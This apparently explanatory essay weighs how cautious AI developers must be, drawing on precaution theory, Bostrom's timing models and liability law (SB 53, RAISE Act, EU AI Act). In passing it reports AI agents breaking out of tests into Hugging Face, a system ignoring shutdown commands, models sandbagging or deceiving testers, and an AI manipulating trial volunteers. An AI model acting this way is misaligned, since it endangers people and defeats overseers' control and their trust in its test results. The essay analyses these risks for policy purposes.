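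American rules have changed repeatedly since then. In December 2017 the government ended its funding pause and required an expert panel to review the riskiest proposals before they could be funded. The panel examined only a handful of projects, and officials did not disclose who sat on it. The unresolved dispute over whether covid-19 came from a laboratory made the subject far more political. In May 2024 the White House announced a broader policy, to take effect a year later. In May 2025, just before that date, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and told officials to write a replacement policy within 120 days. He also asked for a plan to cover research that receives no federal money, which the earlier rules had barely covered.

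This is the closest of the four cases to AI. The researchers create a danger on purpose to defend against it, much as OpenAI did when it tested its agents' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. Safety depends on people following procedures as well as on the laws of nature. The benefits are real but hard to measure, and experts working from the same records give estimates that differ by a factor of millions. AI is harder to control, though, because a government can stop most virus research by withholding money, while the leading AI companies do not need its grants.

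### Can scientists hand the responsibility to someone else?

In 1947 the physicist Percy Bridgman argued that knowledge was so valuable that society should free scientists from worrying about what others might do with it. But the year before, he had warned that an underwater atomic test might ignite the sea, and that the case for running even a slight risk of this looked weak. He feared the public would turn against science if it learned how flimsy the safety argument was.

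Douglas rejects Bridgman's exemption for scientists. She argues that everyone has a duty not to be reckless or negligent, and that a job removes part of this duty only if someone else takes that part over. Defence lawyers may keep quiet about a client's past crimes because the police and prosecutors have the job of uncovering them, but no one has taken over scientists' duty in this way. Knowledge is also not valuable enough to excuse scientists on its own. If it were, we would let researchers test chemicals on our children.

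Douglas thinks society could create a counterpart, but only by taking away freedom that scientists would hate to lose. Many important choices come up in the middle of the work, when a result looks odd or a method has to change, so an overseer would have to follow the project at every stage and have the power to overrule the scientists. "The more oversight scientists submit to, the less responsibility they bear", as Douglas (2011) puts it in *shadows of science and responsibility*, but they lose freedom in proportion.

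AI developers face the same choice. Anthropic has offered to give independent evaluators the same access as its employees. This is close to the continuous oversight Douglas describes, but access alone does not let evaluators stop anything. Until someone outside the company can overrule it, the company keeps the whole duty. A developer that resists such oversight on the grounds that it needs freedom to innovate can't say after a disaster that safety was the government's job.

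Even a powerful overseer may fail. In 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA officials objected angrily, the company's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle exploded, killing seven people. Price (2023) observes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that at least everyone knew whose job it had been to get the decision right. AI had no comparable institutions when he wrote, so he thought responsibility fell more widely for the time being, even on scientific journals that dismissed the danger without the expertise to judge it.

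Price also draws on Douglas's point that the seriousness of a possible mistake should affect how much evidence we demand. Hospitals admit many people with harmless chest pain to avoid sending home one who is having a heart attack. By the same reasoning, dismissing a warning of extinction requires much better evidence than investigating it. This is a good rule for deciding what to check, but it doesn't show that every research programme must stop when a critic gives a frightening warning. Douglas thinks that most research should continue, with changes to how scientists do it.

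Her account is less helpful on who should make the final decision. She is surely right that the people doing the work are usually the first to see its dangers and the best able to check them, but that expertise does not entitle them to accept a risk on everyone else's behalf. Bethe was the right person to calculate whether the test would ignite the atmosphere, but if he had put the chance at three in a million, he would have had no more right than a farmer in India to decide that the test was worth the risk.

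## How much caution can be demanded, and what would it cost?

Paul Berg postponed one experiment, flu researchers paused for a year, and Brookhaven's reviewers saw no reason to delay. People who want AI developers to be careful disagree just as widely about what to ask of them.

| Demand | What the developer must do | Main argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| Test and disclose | Look for dangers with the best known tests, and publish the results | People should know about a danger that someone else creates for them |
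| Reduce the risk as far as practicable | Adopt every safeguard whose burden is in proportion to the risk it removes | A small burden cannot justify leaving others in grave danger |
| Show safety before release | Convince independent reviewers that the risk is below a set limit before anyone uses the system | People have a right not to be put at risk, so whoever overrides it must justify doing so |
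| Show safety before training | Convince the reviewers before creating the system | A dangerous system can do harm before its release |
| Do not build | Stop, for good or until scientists and the public agree to go on | No evidence now available could justify risking everyone's life |

Few people oppose testing and disclosure. Birch failed to test properly, and Aspen hid a result. Cedar ran every known test and still blacked out a continent, which is a reason to also ask for feasible safeguards, such as launching in one region at a time.

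OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, and some agents had reached the internet while still in training. A rule that applied only at release would not have stopped them, which is a reason to make developers show that a model is safe before training it, even if that sounds extreme. But developers often learn what a model can do only by training it, so reviewers would have to judge from smaller models and halt the training at set points to reassess the model.

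Even people who say superintelligence should not be built mostly mean that it should not be built yet. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

### When is uncertainty a reason to hold back?

Regulators once let people keep breathing asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and the proof came too late for many of them. The precautionary principle is a family of rules meant to prevent such mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a weak version and a strong one.

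The weak version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under the declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one excuse for delay and supports testing and practicable safeguards, but it doesn't establish how much anyone must do. The strong version comes from a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. They held that people should take precautions even before science has established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes an activity "should bear the burden of proof". This supports requiring AI developers to show that their systems are safe before they proceed.

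The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long objected that a strong precautionary principle forbids action and inaction alike. Powerful AI might kill everyone, so the principle forbids building it. But a ban might leave us defenceless against an engineered plague that AI could have stopped, or drive the work into a secret military programme, so the principle forbids the ban too. Sunstein (2024) warns in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that eliminating one worst case can create new risks that are just as uncertain.

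Defenders reply that precaution never meant reacting to every conceivable danger. The philosopher Per Sandin would ask what a cautious person would do, and a cautious person would not follow a rule that told her both to ban something and not to ban it. According to Hopster, everyone who works on the precautionary principle seems to agree that only realistic threats should trigger it. This reply rules out far-fetched dangers, but it does not settle the matter for AI, because many experts think AI takeover and engineered plagues are both realistic, and someone still has to compare them.

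In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle, and Sunstein quotes his example. If you choose A, you will either receive $100 or be shot. If you choose B, you will receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, B looks much the better choice. Decision theorists call the rule behind it *maximin*: pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule maximin is far too timid, so Gardiner, who borrowed from John Rawls, would use it only under four conditions:

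- nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes;
- the people choosing care little about what they might gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could turn out unacceptably badly;
- the threats are realistic.

Extinction is plainly unacceptable, and estimates of p(doom) vary so widely that nobody seems to have reliable probabilities. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because a woman with a year to live, for example, cares a great deal about what AI might do for her. Sunstein argues that the principle is trivial when caution requires giving up almost nothing, and that real cases are rarely like that. He thinks eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health, safety and money. He adds that one of Gardiner's examples, genetically modified crops, now looks badly out of date.

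Gardiner's principle also requires the cautious option to guarantee a tolerable outcome. Bostrom would deny that it does, since everyone now alive will die anyway without AI. The principle therefore suits a delay better than a permanent ban, because people who survive a ten-year delay would still get most of AI's benefits.

Sunstein thinks officials are rarely completely ignorant of the probabilities. They can often say at least that a risk lies between, for example, 2% and 30%. If so, Gardiner's principle would seldom apply. But *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that precaution has a better basis than unknown probabilities, because people may reasonably give extra weight to the worst outcomes even when they know the odds. Sunstein also leaves room for precaution, but he would ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and what we would lose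 by guarding against it. We may be able to answer both questions roughly even when we can't estimate the probabilities.

### Must developers prove that their systems are safe?

If the public must prove that an AI system is dangerous, developers may release anything that nobody can yet show to be harmful, whereas requiring developers to prove safety will keep some useful systems from being released. It seems fairer to put the burden of proof on developers, because they create the risk, hold most of the evidence and can pay for more. A needless delay is also easier to correct than human extinction, although it cannot be corrected for patients who die during it.

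Developers cannot meet that burden with the tests they have. Häggström describes the scheme OpenAI adopted in 2023, which is similar to those of its main competitors. Testers rate a model's abilities in hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and acting without human help. The worst of the four ratings determines whether OpenAI may release the model.

Häggström thinks this is circular, because test results mean something only if the model is not deceiving its testers, and whether a model would deceive people is among the things we most need to find out. A later version of OpenAI's scheme listed sandbagging, in which a model pretends to be less capable than it is, as an ability the company was still looking into and did not yet test for. People also tend to keep finding new abilities in leading models for many months after their release.

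Even a model that never deceived anyone would be hard to clear. Bostrom imagines a test that a system fails with the same probability that it would cause a catastrophe, so a system with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time. Suppose you begin by thinking that the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. One pass lowers the average to about 20%, three passes lower it to 9%, and ten lower it to just under 4%. Such tests quickly weed out the terrible systems, but ten perfect results would leave a risk nearly twice as high as Aaronson's limit. (Bostrom expects researchers to make the system safer between tests, which would help.)

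It is fair to demand that developers either show a system is safe or not release it, because any company can hold back a release. Developers may complain that nobody can show a system is safe, but the demand doesn't require them to do so unless they release it. Likewise, a hospital does not treat a surgeon unfairly if it forbids him to operate until he can sterilise his instruments.

The complaint has more force if "proof" means certainty. Nobody can be certain that even a ladder is safe, so the demand would amount to a ban, and people who want a ban should argue for one openly. People making a fair demand would state what evidence is enough, such as several independent arguments that the risk is below a stated limit, checked by people the developer does not pay. If no developer can meet a reasonable standard, developers should not build the system yet, and they have not been wronged.

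### The case for hurrying

In an October 2023 manifesto in praise of technology, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen claimed that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder" (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

Taken literally, this claim is false. Murderers intend to kill, while people who want to slow AI down are trying to prevent deaths. If failing to save a stranger were murder, anyone who paid for a holiday instead of malaria nets would be guilty of it. But a government that bans a technology goes beyond failing to help, because it stops other people from helping. A policeman who holds up an ambulance needs a good reason, such as that its brakes don't work, and the government needs one too.

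A second Fortune article (2023) asked whether anyone seriously wants to slow AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen would say about the lives AI might end. This is a reasonable answer to him if narrow medical tools can deliver most of the cures, but a weaker one if the cures depend on the powerful general systems that critics want to stop.

Bostrom compares humanity, deciding whether to build superintelligence, to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and the rest of us will die within decades. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because a person who declines to play will be fine.

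His simplest calculation gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. If AI could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live for about 1,400 years. Building it at once raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true of any risk below 97%.

Bostrom does not conclude that we should accept a 97% risk, and life expectancy is an odd way to judge a risk that high. A lottery that killed 97% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years would also raise the average. The 97% limit also depends heavily on his assumptions. Under his formulas, it falls to about 44% if people discount future years by 3% annually, and to 33% if AI adds only 20 years to the average life.

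He asks, more usefully, how long to wait if safety research makes AI less dangerous every year. Waiting is worthwhile until another year of delay would prevent fewer deaths from AI than it would allow from other causes. The table applies his basic formula, which has no discounting.

| Risk of extinction if built today | Best wait if the risk shrinks by 1% of its size each year | By 10% | By half |
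|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

The oddest result is that people should build powerful AI at once if the risk of catastrophe is 50% and research hardly reduces that risk, because they would gain little by waiting. Many people would conclude instead that nobody should build it at all.

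The formula also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which fits an average of 40 remaining years, but at present only about 0.75% do. With the lower figure, the best wait for a 20% risk that shrinks by a tenth each year grows from eight months to about 11 years. The right answer lies somewhere between the two, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

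In Bostrom's fuller models, researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. He therefore suggests developing it quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before putting it to full use. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A leading company could pause by using up its lead over its rivals, but he notes that present leads are only a few months. The Hugging Face break-in is a further problem for his plan, because it shows that a system can do harm before it is put to full use.

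Bostrom also points out that people's interests in speed differ. A healthy ten-year-old has an interest in going slower, while the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and are less able to wait. Anyone who gives priority to the worst off therefore has a reason to go faster.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström is appalled by Bostrom's paper. He complains that Bostrom leaves out future generations and consent, and ignores what people want. He doubts that most ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. The Australian survey gives some support for this, though the reward in it was much smaller.

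In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, another critic predicted that people would cite its calculation to argue for speed, although it assumes away almost all the moral problems. The reply was that counting only existing people may be one part of a more plausible view. That is a fair defence of the paper, but not of a company that relied on the paper to justify a launch.

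Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further than Bostrom. He calls extinction "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen", and thinks that being dead doesn't matter to the dead. But this view removes the main reason for hurrying, because if dying at 30 instead of 80 is no great loss, then dying at 1,400 instead of 80 can't be a great gain.

### What would a year's delay have to achieve?

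About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of humanity. Suppose AI would prevent all those deaths. Delaying it by a year would then result in 60 million deaths, the same as the number expected from a 0.75% risk of extinction. If we count only people alive now, the delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Each row of the table below changes one assumption.

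| Assumption | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death | 0.75 |
| AI would also end a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 0.85 |
| Existing AI tools prevent a third of the deaths during the delay | 0.5 |
| AI will still have a 50% chance of killing everyone after the delay | 0.375 |
| We count years of life: ten for each person who dies this year, 40 for the average person | 0.19 |
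| AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths | 0.075 |
| We also count ten million billion future people | 0.0000006 |

Most of these changes make delay easier to justify, because the starting assumption is so optimistic about AI. It is hard to believe that any technology could end all death within a year of its arrival. But even if the cures came a decade after AI, delaying AI by a year would still delay them by a year.

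Whether a year of research could cut the risk by 0.75 points depends on how large the risk is. If it is 10%, researchers would have to remove less than a tenth of it, which sounds achievable. If it is 2%, they would have to remove more than a third. If it is 0.5%, even removing all of it would not justify a year's delay on these terms. Someone who counts future generations would accept a long delay for almost any reduction, and Bostrom argued for a similar conclusion in 2003. Researchers tend to solve the easiest problems first, so the first year of delay is likely to achieve more than the tenth year. An argument for waiting one year therefore does not justify waiting 20.

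Delay can also increase the risk. Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, might do harm. Work might move to less careful countries or to the military. Computer chips might keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden jump in AI capability when it ends. A short pause might become a permanent ban. If one pause in ten added five percentage points to the risk of extinction, a pause would have to cut that risk by about 1.4 points whenever it worked to offset this.

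The calculation treats a death from AI and a death from cancer as equally bad, but rights theorists think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save someone. A developer whose system wipes out humanity has killed people who would otherwise have lived for decades, so on their view even a smaller cut in the risk would justify the delay. This is also the best answer to Andreessen, although it applies less clearly to governments, because a government that imposed a delay would be stopping others from saving lives.

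### Could safety work make things worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. If you give it to her, she will climb higher before she falls, and may die instead of breaking a few bones. You should therefore refuse. They argue that safety work on AI may be like the chalk:

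1. An AI system will sooner or later fail and kill a great many people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety work prevents early failures, so AI will be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.

They offer this as a puzzle and invite readers to say which step is wrong. An optimist would deny that failure is certain, because safeguards might improve faster than the danger grows. They reply to the optimist that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction. That is a good reason to expect some failures, but not to treat catastrophe as certain.

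Another response is to limit the damage from a fall. They concede that fixing handles to the rock might be a good idea even if the handles let the climber go higher, since she could grab them as she fell. The equivalent for AI might be a manual switch at every power station. But they doubt such measures could keep up with a system whose power had no limit.

The argument's more serious weakness is that it covers only the first failure. They describe a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but you should obviously still save it. They reply that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself, so an early disaster could prevent a later one.

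Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, build a different argument on that possibility. In their example, a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes, and a stronger system later gets past the device and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned further development. Cappelen and his coauthors cite the *Hindenburg* disaster, which ended the development of airships, though they admit that cars kill over a million people a year without being banned.

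They accept that this hidden downside of safety work is hard to estimate, and that it does not mean we should let any given accident happen. But they want safety researchers to put more effort into turning accidents and near misses into support for a ban. They add that people who want a ban may have a reason to prefer making companies pay after an accident over licensing models before release, because licensing would prevent more accidents.

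In a published reply, *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that anyone may make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be needed. They also doubt that doing so would bring about a ban. A company could describe a small accident as a glitch it can fix, while a very large one might come too late. A deceptive system might give no warning at all. And people who did nothing to prevent a disaster would struggle to get anyone to listen to them afterwards. Sterri and Skjelbred propose using the anger of workers whom AI replaces to build support for a ban, though they admit that this is ethically dubious too.

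The events of 2026 suggest a less grim way to get a warning. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, yet people in the industry soon called for ways to slow AI down. Those calls have not yet produced a law, so a near miss may frighten people less than a ruined city would. But people can learn from a failure that a safeguard caught, if they hear about it. In the example of the city, the fatal mistake was to carry on after a near miss. A duty to disclose near misses would make that mistake less likely without sacrificing anyone.

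Safety work could also backfire by making people bolder. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who want to save their own lives should accept even more. If better safety techniques lower the risk to a level they accept, they may launch a system that is still too dangerous for everyone else. That is a reason to pair safety research with rules about release, not to do less of it.

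### How much must a developer give up?

A company that is strictly cautious could lose its lead and its investors' money. Philosophers call a duty too demanding if it asks people to sacrifice too much of their own lives, but they usually say this about duties to help. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that if we ought to ruin our clothes to save a child from drowning in a pond, we ought also to give away most of what we have to people who are starving. Many readers thought that asked too much. Hardly anyone thinks the duty not to push children into ponds is too demanding. Similarly, a factory owner who learns that his plant is poisoning a town is not justified in keeping it open just because closing it would ruin him.

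Exposing people to a risk lies somewhere between harming them and failing to rescue them. A duty never to impose any risk would be too demanding, because it would forbid almost every action (the problem of paralysis). So the size of the sacrifice matters, but only relative to the danger. Suppose a company could remove a one-in-1,000 risk by giving up $100 billion. If the risk is of a million deaths, the company would pay $100 million for each expected life saved, about ten times the value American regulators usually put on saving a life, and it could fairly object that this was too much. If the risk is of human extinction, it would pay $12,500 for each expected life saved, and the same objection would be absurd.

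Personal sacrifice limits what we can ask of an engineer more than what we can ask of a company. We can excuse an engineer for not giving up her career when leaving would barely slow the project. But we would not excuse a founder who kept a dangerous project going because he did not want to give up his place in history. People may often put their own interests ahead of helping strangers, but they may not risk strangers' lives for something they don't need.

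Patients who would die while AI development was delayed have the best claim that strict caution demands too much. They endanger nobody, and they would lose far more than any investor. A developer that speaks on their behalf could show it is sincere by using its existing models for medicine while it waits to build anything more dangerous.

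## What does the law demand of developers now?

In the United States, the law mostly requires AI developers to disclose information and keep their safety promises, and people who get hurt can sue. The European Union goes further and requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce the risks they find. Neither requires a company to show that a powerful system is safe before building it.

### What counts as reasonable care

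People can sue a developer for negligence if its failure to take reasonable care harms them. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand treated conduct as negligent if the probability of harm multiplied by its severity exceeds the burden of preventing it (P × L > B). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk when the man in charge of it had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand thought the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

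Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that a developer is about to test how well its AI agents can hack. There is a 2% chance that the agents will escape and do $100 million of damage to another company, an expected loss of $2 million. A monitor that reads the agents' reasoning would halve the risk, and a stronger sandbox would halve the remaining risk. The last column adds a one-in-a-million chance that escaped agents kill a million people, with each life valued at $10 million.

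| Precaution | Cost | Expected loss prevented, property damage only | Expected loss prevented, with the chance of a million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | $0.4 million | $1 million | $6 million |
| Stronger sandbox as well | $2 million | $0.5 million | $3 million |

The developer must use the monitor whether or not the court counts the deaths, but it must use the sandbox only if the court does count them. If the chance of a million deaths were one in a billion, the sandbox would be too expensive to require even with the deaths counted, and no plaintiff could prove which figure was right.

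A developer can be negligent even if it did what all its competitors do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had lost their barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio, so their captains missed the weather forecasts that sent four other tugs into shelter. Only one company routinely supplied its tugs with radios, but Hand still held the two tugs' owners liable, because "courts must in the end say what is required". By the same reasoning, a court could find every leading AI company negligent if none of them monitored its agents during hacking tests.

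But radios were cheap and worked well. Hand did not expect tug owners to invent new safety equipment, and many of the safeguards that AI needs do not exist yet. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specialises in AI governance, argues in Noema that a developer is currently liable only if it failed to take an established precaution that would have prevented the injury. If a company runs all the standard tests and someone then tricks its model into operating a huge scam, Weil thinks the company would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were weak.

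Negligence cases also tend to ignore whether someone should have taken up a risky activity at all, which is the question critics of AI care about most. When a driver hits someone, the court asks whether he was speeding or texting, not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to everyone else. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking how carefully a company trained and released its model but not whether it should have built it.

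### Paying without being at fault

If someone's pet tiger bites off your hand, the owner must compensate you even if he locked the cage properly. American courts also apply strict liability to activities that are "abnormally dangerous", meaning that they are uncommon and create large risks even when people are careful. Strict liability covers only the foreseeable harm that makes the activity so dangerous. A demolition company is strictly liable for flying rubble, but not if someone trips over a crate of its dynamite.

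Weil wants courts to extend the same treatment to the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody understands. Cedar, which ran every known test, would then have to pay for the deaths its system caused. Strict liability also gives a developer a reason to hold a model back when the best available safeguards are not good enough, whereas negligence law gives it little reason to go beyond the usual precautions.

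Courts may not agree, because they usually refuse to call a common activity abnormally dangerous, and people use AI products every day. This is one reason drivers are not strictly liable for accidents. Weil's case is stronger if the activity is building the most advanced models, because only a few companies do that. A 1990 decision by Judge Richard Posner gives him some support. Posner refused to hold a chemical company strictly liable for a spill from a railway tank car because ordinary care could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough. Ordinary care may well not be enough to prevent accidents with advanced AI, which would be a reason to apply strict liability.

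In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil admits that his remedies are much more controversial than his account of the existing law.

### Damages for near misses

Even if a developer is strictly liable for a catastrophe, it may not be able to pay. At $10 million a life, a million deaths is a loss of $10 trillion. A developer would go bankrupt long before it had paid that, and past that point it has no financial reason to care whether its system kills a million people or ten million. Insurance would not cover the rest. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Weil explains in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*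 that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate.

He therefore proposes making developers pay for the risk of such disasters when their systems cause smaller harms that could easily have been much worse. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The company would compensate them and also pay punitive damages, because a system willing to deceive people to reach its goal might have done something far worse if it had waited for a better opportunity.

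Whether this would deter a company enough depends on how often near misses happen. Suppose a developer and its insurers could pay at most $50 billion. A disaster that killed a million people would cost 200 times as much, so the developer would bear the full expected loss only if there were at least 200 near misses for every such disaster and courts awarded $50 billion for each. For human extinction, a loss of $80,000 trillion at the same value per life, there would have to be 1.6 million near misses. Weil concedes that if there are only about ten near misses for each catastrophe, even punitive damages would probably not make developers guard against the worst ones. So although any board would take the prospect of a $50 billion award seriously, his proposal is much better suited to a disaster on the scale of a power cut than to extinction.

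American judges might also refuse to award such sums. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the volunteers received $5 million for their injuries, the punitive damages meant to reflect the risk of a catastrophe would usually have to be less than $50 million.

Companies might also learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without making a large one less likely. Weil would reduce this danger by allowing punitive damages only where the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the risk of the large one. A rule that only stopped the drug-trial system from contacting volunteers would not meet his condition, but training it not to deceive people might.

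Proving what caused the harm is a problem under both ordinary and strict liability. If a company publishes a model that helps its rivals catch up, and the leading company then rushes out a dangerous product, Weil accepts that the victims could not plausibly sue the company that published the model. Nor can anyone sue over an election that AI-generated lies have distorted. Even when a case reaches a jury, jurors may shift an AI system's share of the fault onto the victim, as the mock-juror study found.

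Critics fear that strict liability would stop useful work. Weil replies that if a product's benefits outweigh its risks, customers will pay enough to cover the damages, so developers will hold back only when they should. But a developer can't charge for all the good it does. If its model helps a university find a cure, most of the benefit goes to patients who never paid the developer, but the developer is still liable to everyone the model harms. So it might abandon a system that would do more good than harm. Strict liability might also drive developers to countries with weaker laws.

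These problems help explain why Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would use lawsuits mainly to fill gaps until governments bring in proper regulation. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, because he thinks liability deals directly with the main problem, which is that developers impose risks they do not pay for. His plan, as described in Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), would also require developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous abilities. That may be the most practical part, because an insurer would examine a model before it had hurt anyone and could refuse to cover it.

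### California, New York and Europe

Legislators have so far preferred disclosure rules. The table compares the main laws on the most advanced models as of early December 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new model | Similar to California's | Evaluate models, and assess and reduce "systemic risks" |
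| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can officials withdraw a model? | No | No | Yes |

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its strictest duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies catastrophic risks, when it brings in outside assessors, and how it decides whether to release a model. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, and it must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. This last duty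 matters because the Hugging Face break-in took place during an internal test.

SB 53 lets each company decide what to put in its framework, so a developer that promises little has little to comply with. A developer may also release a model after an alarming test result, as long as it reports the result honestly and its own framework doesn't forbid the release. The maximum fine equals only 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company these duties cover. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

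The law defines catastrophic risk broadly by the amount of harm but narrowly by its cause. More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, is enough harm. But the model must have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or done something without real human oversight that amounts to a cyberattack or would be a serious crime if a person did it. Hazel's system would probably qualify because it ignored shutdown commands. Alder's killed a million people but probably would not qualify, because it only failed in cold weather.

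Developers also don't have to report most near misses. Unless the harm is catastrophic, they must report a loss of control only if it kills or injures somebody. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such deception. This wording leaves a serious gap, under which OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face.

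SB 53 gives safety staff some of what AI employees asked for in their 2024 letter. Large developers must provide an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, and no developer may punish safety staff for reporting a substantial danger to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority. This part of the law would not protect a researcher dismissed for what he told an outside evaluator such as METR.

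The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and agreed to sign it only with amendments that brought it closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended act omits the ban, but it lets the state's financial regulator write further rules, so the duties could become stricter without a new vote.

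The EU AI Act (2024) comes closest to imposing a duty to be safe. Developers must look for systemic risks, which include loss of control and help with weapons, and must mitigate them. The European Commission can fine a company, order it to reduce a serious risk, or take its model off the European market. However, the act does not specify how far a company must reduce the risk, and it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the act covers the incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations. The exemption may be the reason for this dispute. The EU's AI Office has asked both companies for information about the incidents.

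Europe is also about to extend a form of strict liability to AI. From 9 December 2026, its revised Product Liability Directive will cover software in new products, and people injured by a defective system will not have to prove that its maker was careless. A court may presume the defect, or that it caused the harm, if the technology is too complex for them to prove it. But in most cases the maker is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Cedar would therefore have a defence in Europe that it would not have under Weil's proposal.

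### Can the American government stop a release?

The American government does not officially license AI models. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at first, at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

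Officials can therefore sometimes stop a dangerous model, but developers have no published safety standard to meet. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. The accord the companies signed at the White House in September is public, but EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that it has no mandatory timetable and no penalty for breaking it.

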